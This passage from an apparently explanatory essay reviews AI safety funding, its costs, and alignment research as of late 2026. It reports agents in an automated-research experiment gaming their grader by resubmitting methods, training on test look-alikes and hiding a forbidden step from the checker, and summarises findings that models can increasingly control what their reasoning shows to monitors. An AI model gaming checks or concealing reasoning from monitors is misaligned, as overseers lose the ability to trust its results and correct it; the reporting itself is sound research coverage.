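The early money may have helped more by developing researchers than by producing discoveries. Dario Amodei advised Open Philanthropy, sat on the panel that reviewed the 2015 grant proposals, co-wrote *Concrete Problems* and the preference paper, and in 2021 co-founded Anthropic. Most of those who began in 2015 had years of experience by the time ChatGPT appeared. Nobody can say how many would have entered the field without the grants.

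### Alignment at the end of 2026

AI systems now do some of this research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic on ten known faults, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and leaking private information. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small language model and shared their results. A separate program scored each method on several tests and rejected those that damaged the model's general abilities.

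The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method did better on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, while the people earned $150 an hour.

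Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a fair comparison. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. Even so, the result is a striking answer to the claim that nobody can work productively on alignment. Ng's doubt, however, was about evil superintelligence, whereas this work concerns faults that people already know how to measure, in models far weaker than the best. When the agents aimed at only one test, their methods did not work on others.

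Chen and colleagues also found cheating in about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4%) and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Others made training data that imitated the test, or hid a forbidden step from the program that checked their code. The researchers caught these cases because they had written down the rules and could inspect the code.

Much of alignment research has no such check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the field includes many fuzzy tasks on which people can't easily tell good work from bad. Even if the AI systems doing the research aren't trying to sabotage anything, they could produce a convincing safety case with a systematic mistake that neither people nor other AI systems notice. A company would then release a dangerous machine, sincerely believing it was safe. That would be worse than an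 admitted failure, which would at least give the company a reason to stop.

On 2 December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The report states that "Alignment is not solved". Developers therefore rely on monitors, which are usually other AI models that read an agent's actions and written reasoning and try to stop it before it does harm.

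This defence is getting weaker. The institute found that recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning and are better at controlling what the reasoning shows when asked to. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the assessment, that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are declining faster than they expected. One of the recent incidents of agents misbehaving happened during the institute's own tests.

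Monitoring of this kind gives Ng some further support. It depends on models that think in readable English, and nobody could have worked on it in 2015 because nobody knew then that companies would build such models. But relying on it is risky, because readable thinking is a lucky feature of the current design that the next design may lack.

Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, told a US Senate subcommittee in September that capabilities are outpacing alignment. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, gives the example of a task to speed up the code for training a small model, in which Claude made the code 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. Apollo sells monitoring software, so he has a financial interest in the warning. The comparison is also one-sided, because no similar figure exists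 for how well people can control such a model, and the lack of one after eleven years of research is a fair criticism of the field.

### What the alarm cost

The sceptics thought safety research would fail and also do harm. Ng said fear of AI was causing leaders to misallocate resources. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* indicates how much money this could have involved. It estimates that organisations spent $1.75 million on AI safety in 2014, nearly all of it at MIRI and Bostrom's institute in Oxford, then about $3.3 million in 2015 and perhaps $6.6 million in 2016.

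Companies were already spending billions of dollars a year on AI. Even if "billions" meant only two, safety's share in 2015 was:

3.3 million ÷ 2 billion ≈ 0.17%

The grants also diverted few researchers from other work. Open Philanthropy was surprised that many of the 2015 projects had an average budget of about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. Some recipients were continuing work they would have done anyway, which is a poor use of a safety grant but takes nobody away from other research.

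Ng also feared that talk of superintelligence would draw attention away from nearer problems, above all the loss of jobs. But the grant programme funded work on these problems, if only on a small scale. It gave the computer scientist Moshe Vardi $69,000 for a meeting on AI and the future of work, and paid for a Stanford study of how to keep the economic effects of AI beneficial. Research on biased algorithms also grew quickly in the same years.

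The best test of crowding out came in 2025, when Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. People who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophes, but no less worried about bias, disinformation or lost jobs. Surveys can't measure how legislators or editors divide their time, so the complaint may still be partly true of them.

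In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award, named after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, to "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse". The alarmists won 27% of a public vote, ahead of nine other nominees that included campaigners for a ban on killer robots and states that limited automatic number-plate readers. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, said doomsday talk would scare policymakers and the public and "erode support for more research, development, and adoption" (ITIF, 2016). He admitted that Musk was no Luddite and that hardly anyone was investing more in AI research than Musk.

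Investment did not collapse. By 2025 Zuckerberg was describing misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars as the smaller risk. The alarm seems to have attracted investment, because fear of what others might build helped create both OpenAI and Anthropic. If the warnings of 2014 changed the speed of AI development, they may well have increased it.

Some restrictions followed, though many had little to do with superintelligence. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023 because of how it handled personal data. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans uses such as social scoring and mostly regulates ordinary products. It also requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Concern about nearer harms, which Ng thought deserved more attention, has been at least as likely to produce rules as fear of extinction has.

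There were smaller harms that nobody has measured, such as the nervousness about studying AI among high school students Ng met in 2023. The restrictions ITIF feared may still come. In July 2026, 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to prepare a way of slowing development, and they would welcome some of those restrictions. But they were responding to the systems they were building, whereas ITIF was worried in 2016 about what Musk and Hawking might make people imagine.
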